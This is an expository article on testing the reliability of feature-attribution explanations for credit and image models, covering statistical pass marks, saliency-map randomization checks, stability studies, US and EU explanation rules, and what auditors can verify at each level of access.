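The loan's duration made the top five in 18 of 20 retrained networks, or 90%. Suppose step 2 required the same result in at least 80% of all networks trained by this recipe. The test does not establish that, because the exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 68% to 99%. If the true rate were exactly 80%, the duration would still make the top five in 18 or more of 20 networks 21% of the time.

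Fourteen out of fourteen would be enough. At a true rate of 80%, an unbroken run of 14 has a probability of $0.8^{14}$, or 4.4%, which is below the 5% allowed by one-sided 95% confidence. Thirteen out of thirteen just misses, at 5.5%. But a plan that allows no exceptions also fails many features that deserve to pass:

| Pass mark | Chance of passing at a true rate of 80% | At 90% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
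| 14 of 14 | 4.4% | 23% | 49% |
| At least 21 of 22 | 4.8% | 34% | 70% |
| At least 28 of 30 | 4.4% | 41% | 81% |

For a small tabular network, 30 runs are worth the extra computing. The auditor has to choose the row before the test starts, because if the bank trains 14 networks, sees one exception and then extends the test to 22, the chance of wrongly passing a feature with a true rate of 80% rises to 7%.

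A bank that claims all five features pass can test each at 5%, because the claim is wrong only if a feature that falls short of the standard passes its own test. If the bank instead reports whichever of the five pass, it has up to a 25% chance of at least one false report. Testing each at 1% limits that chance to 5%, but a feature then needs 21 selections out of 21 to pass. The features should come from the deployed network's list, because the highest count among the retrained networks is probably partly luck.

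A high rate can also be uninformative about this applicant, since the retrained networks might list duration for 85% of all applicants. An auditor should therefore see the rate for other applicants alongside the rate for this one.

### Stable maps that ignore the network

An edge detector marks the places in a photograph where the brightness changes abruptly. It gives the same map on every run and after any retraining because it does not use the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that some saliency methods produce maps strikingly similar to an edge detector's, and proposed a test for methods whose maps also do not depend on the network.

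The parameter-randomization test computes a map from the trained network, then replaces the output layer's weights with random numbers and computes a new map. It continues towards the input, one layer or block at a time, until no trained weights remain. A second version randomizes only one layer. If the map hardly changes, it cannot help anyone find a fault in the trained weights. A companion test trains a second network on shuffled labels, which it can only memorize, and compares the two networks' maps.

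Randomizing the weights of an image network called Inception v3 and two smaller networks changed the maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM, but not those from guided backpropagation or its combination with Grad-CAM. For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on whether the scores kept their signs. The rank correlation between signed scores and the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but with absolute values it stayed well above zero, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks had been randomized.

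Multiplication by the input explains much of this. Suppose 80% of the pixels in a picture of a handwritten digit are background with the value zero. Gradient times input gives them all a score of zero, whatever the network's weights. The top 10% of pixels must then come from the remaining 20%, so two maps with unrelated gradients share about half of their top pixels instead of the 10% expected by chance.

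Later work weakens the test as a way of ranking methods. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that pure noise gets an excellent score. SSIM contains the covariance of the two maps, which is zero for independent noise. The expected absolute value of SSIM can then be as low as

$$\frac{c_2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2}$$

or lower. With a variance of 0.05 in each map and the common choice $c_2 = 0.0009$, this is 0.009. A plain gradient map is speckled, so part of its good result may come from its noise.

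Their other objection is to randomizing the network from the top down. In a network $g(\phi(x))$, this leaves the lower part $\phi$ with its trained weights while the upper part $g$ is random. If $\phi$ does not respond to a pixel, the output cannot respond to it either, whatever $g$ is, so a faithful map should give that pixel a low score both before and after $g$ is randomized. When Binder and colleagues randomized the layers of the image network VGG-16 above the twelfth, relevance propagation still gave little weight to the surface of a lake and to grass. In ResNet-34, connections that skip layers carried so much of the signal past a randomized layer that the class scores before and after were clearly correlated, so the map should stay similar too.

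Binder and colleagues also compared the randomization test with one that measures how the prediction changes when parts of the image are covered. Guided backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation did much better on this second test than the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, whereas the randomization test ranked the two groups in the opposite order.

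The task can also affect the outcome. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) built images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and their maps looked different from those of a network with random weights. In an ordinary photograph of one centred object, both networks may highlight the object, the trained one because the object matters to the label and the random one because the object has the strongest edges. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that results also depend on how the random weights are drawn.

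A recent application shows why the test is still worth running. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) applied it to a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. After every layer had been randomized, one form of relevance propagation kept an absolute rank correlation of 0.45 with its original maps, the highest of all the methods tested. The same form was also the most stable under small input changes, with a maximum sensitivity of 0.17, compared with 1.29 for the plain gradient. An auditor who checked only stability under noise would have ranked it first. It also beat the plain gradient when the study deleted the highest-scoring pixels and measured the fall in the output, so a map that does not change completely under randomization is not necessarily useless.

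The study proposes comparing the paths that scores take back through the network instead of comparing the finished maps. Trained and random networks differ sharply in these paths, even where their maps look alike. But the recipient of an explanation sees only the map, so a difference in the paths does not make the map more informative.

In an audit, randomization is most useful as a warning. The auditor can randomize all the weights several times and report the top-K overlap with the deployed network's list next to the overlap across seeds. If the two are about equal, as they nearly were for the plain gradient in the text classifiers with untrained heads, a stable explanation is little evidence of what the network learned in training. Noise can pass the randomization test, but recomputing the explanation exposes it because noise changes from run to run.

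A badly written or deliberately misleading program can still pass both tests. If it picks five features at random, using the network's weights to set the seed, the list is the same on every run and changes whenever the weights do. To catch this, the auditor can replace the listed features with typical values and check that this changes the bank's score more than replacing five randomly chosen features does.

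### Whether attributions can serve as evidence

Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, argue that calling a model's explanations stable means nothing until one names the attribution method, much as a claim of statistical significance needs a named test. They trained three image networks to classify chest X-rays and compared each network's maps at two stages of training, before and after fine-tuning its lower layers. They used 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages. Both attribution methods are variants of Grad-CAM. LayerCAM weights each position by its own gradient, while Grad-CAM++ weights whole feature maps with the help of higher-order derivatives. The maps agreed as follows:

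| Network | Jaccard index, LayerCAM | Jaccard index, Grad-CAM++ | Pearson correlation, LayerCAM | Pearson correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.39 |

By the Jaccard index, InceptionV3 is the most stable network under LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 is the most stable under Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting therefore want studies to test at least two methods and applications for medical devices to name the method used. The best argument for their position is that a supplier could otherwise report only the method that makes its network look more stable. If a hospital later switched from the method named in the application, clinicians would see explanations that no regulator had checked.

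Measured by correlation, ResNet50V2 is the most stable network under both methods, but it has the lowest Jaccard index under both. Stability therefore also depends on the measure, which weakens the advice to prefer DenseNet201. The Jaccard indices have no chance level for comparison. They measure the overlap between pixels above a fifth of the normalized scale, and two unrelated masks that each cover 60% of an image would have an index of 0.43. The experiment compares stages of training rather than seeds, so it does not estimate how much explanations vary when a network is retrained.

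A bank can meet the main part of this demand by stating its method, measure and settings in the claim. Two methods do not have to agree, because they can measure different things. The bank needs a second method only if it claims that its network's explanations are stable in general.

A more permissive position is that attributions count as evidence as long as the bank discloses their uncertainty. Hwang and colleagues advise treating a single SHAP explanation as one draw from a distribution. In their main example, a network refuses a loan, and the first run lists the credit amount, existing credit lines and the loan's duration as reasons. A second run on the same network lists savings, the current account and credit history. An applicant who saw only one of these lists wouldn't know that the reasons vary between runs, but counts of how often each reason appears over many runs would show it.

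The best argument for disclosure is that other evidence, such as a laboratory measurement, is reported with its error so that the reader can decide whether it is precise enough. Disclosure can also show which source of disagreement to work on. In experiments by Hwang and colleagues, retraining generally caused more disagreement than the explanation's own sampling on the smaller data sets, and less on the larger ones. Averaging more samples would reduce the disagreement from sampling but could not remove the disagreement from retraining.

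Disclosing how well repeated runs agree reveals only errors that vary between runs. For example, a risk score might rise by 0.4 for each past default, up to two, and then stay flat. For an applicant with three defaults, the plain gradient with respect to defaults would be zero, so every run would leave them out of the list even though they raised the score by 0.8. The bank could still truthfully report perfect agreement.

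That example is the best argument for the strictest position, that gradients should not serve as evidence about individual decisions at all. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to the record, while an applicant wants to know how this application differed from one that would be approved. Sarpong and Commey also advise caution more generally because gradient methods do not by themselves establish causal effects. They also cite a proof by Blair Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

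The objection is strongest against the plain gradient. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of no defaults would assign the full 0.8 to the defaults. But for a table with 20 features, the bank hardly needs gradients. It can replace each feature in turn with a reference value, which takes 20 runs of the network. Another 190 runs would test every pair, in case two features can substitute for each other. The measured effects still depend on the reference values, but anyone can check them by rerunning the network, so they are better evidence for the refusal letter. Gradients save far more work for an image with 150,528 values, where a reviewer can use them to choose which regions to cover and test first.

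### What the law asks for

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit has to give specific reasons under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the lender to disclose the principal reasons, which must accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored. If the lender used a credit scoring system, it may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The comment sets no fixed number of reasons, but states that "disclosure of more than four reasons is not likely to be helpful". A US letter should therefore usually give four or fewer reasons ($K \le 4$), and the gap that matters in the bank's case is between the fourth and fifth scores.

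A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that used a credit score to list up to four key factors that affected the score, or five if one of them is the number of credit inquiries. Listing these factors does not satisfy the lender's duty to give its reasons for the refusal.

The CFPB does not prescribe one method for selecting reasons. It describes two that are acceptable. Both pick the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below an average, taken either over all applicants or over those whose total score was at or slightly above the minimum passing score. Any other method is acceptable if its results are "substantially similar". In a linear scorecard, factor $i$ contributes $w_i x_i$ points, so the shortfall is

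$$w_i(\bar x_i - x_i)$$

where $\bar x_i$ is the average value. This is the Integrated Gradients score with the average applicant as baseline, apart from the sign. The plain gradient gives only $|w_i|$, which is the same for every applicant. If savings has a weight of 2 and the applicant is 3 units below average, the shortfall is 6. If years in the job has a weight of 5 and the applicant is 0.1 below average, it is 0.5. The plain gradient would nevertheless put years in the job first. It is hard to see how a bank could call that result substantially similar.

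Lenders that use complex models are not exempt from giving accurate reasons for their credit decisions. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB told lenders that they may not rely on the checklist in its sample forms if the listed reasons do not specifically and accurately state the principal reasons for the decision. The CFPB now labels the circular's page as archived, but the comment on the regulation also requires accuracy.

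Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the high-risk systems listed in the act's Annex III, including those that assess creditworthiness, when a decision based on them has legal or similarly significant effects. The organisation that uses the system must provide the explanation.

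The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the EU AI Act in July 2026. The amended act's *Article 113* keeps the general start date of 2 August 2026 and does not list Article 86, which contains the right to an explanation, among the exceptions, so that right appears to apply already. But the exceptions postpone Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and Section 1 contains the rules that classify a system as high-risk. A bank could argue that it has no legally high-risk system before that date, so it is uncertain whether applicants can enforce the right earlier.

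Neither the US rules nor Article 86 sets a reproducibility standard, such as a number of reruns, a minimum overlap or a test with retrained networks. The US duty of accuracy still gives the bank a reason to recompute the explanation. If two runs on the same network and record produce different principal reasons, at least one list probably omits a reason that the bank had to disclose. Different reasons from a retrained network don't raise this problem, because that network did not score the application.

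Elangovan and Ting describe a proposal by researchers affiliated with the US Food and Drug Administration for assessing explanations in medical devices. The criteria are plausibility, agreement with the model's mechanism, usefulness to clinicians, and consistency when the input changes. The proposal tests consistency for one attribution method at a time, and it is not a legal requirement.

### What an auditor can reach

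The tests an auditor can run depend on what the bank is willing to open:

| Access | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|
| Letters only | Whether the reasons are specific, and how many there are |
| Queries to the network | The effect of replacing features; the stability of the prediction under noise |
| Weights and explanation program | Recomputation, margins, input noise and parameter randomization |
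| Training data, training program and computing power | Retraining with new seeds |

An auditor needs the model's weights to compute exact gradients. With queries alone, the auditor can estimate the derivative for each feature by changing that feature slightly. For 20 features, this takes 21 queries, one for the original input and one for each feature. The method can fail if the model returns rounded scores. If the derivative is 0.31, a step of 0.01 changes the output by about 0.003, which may not show in a probability rounded to two decimals. A larger step measures the average slope over that step, which can differ from the gradient. The method doesn't work for a language model that accepts only text, because the auditor can't change an embedding by a small amount.

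The bank can keep its weights private and still allow most of the tests. The auditor can send a program to run on the bank's computers and receive only the lists and scores, along with a checksum of the weights used for the decision. The auditor should pick the applicants after the bank has fixed the network and the method. The auditor should also supply the seeds, after the bank has fixed its training program. Otherwise the bank could train 100 networks, show only the 20 that agree best, and pass almost any test.

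Repeating explanations can take a lot of computing time. One of Hwang and colleagues' configurations, with 9,000 people and 100 background records, took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, and five runs took five times as long. An auditor can reduce the time by testing a random sample of applicants.

An outside auditor seldom has the computing power and training data to pretrain a large language model again. If the developer provides the fine-tuning data and code, the auditor can repeat that stage, but the results support a claim only about models fine-tuned from that same pretrained model. Otherwise, the auditor can still examine the deployed model's explanation of a particular decision, but should mark the claim about models built the same way as untested.
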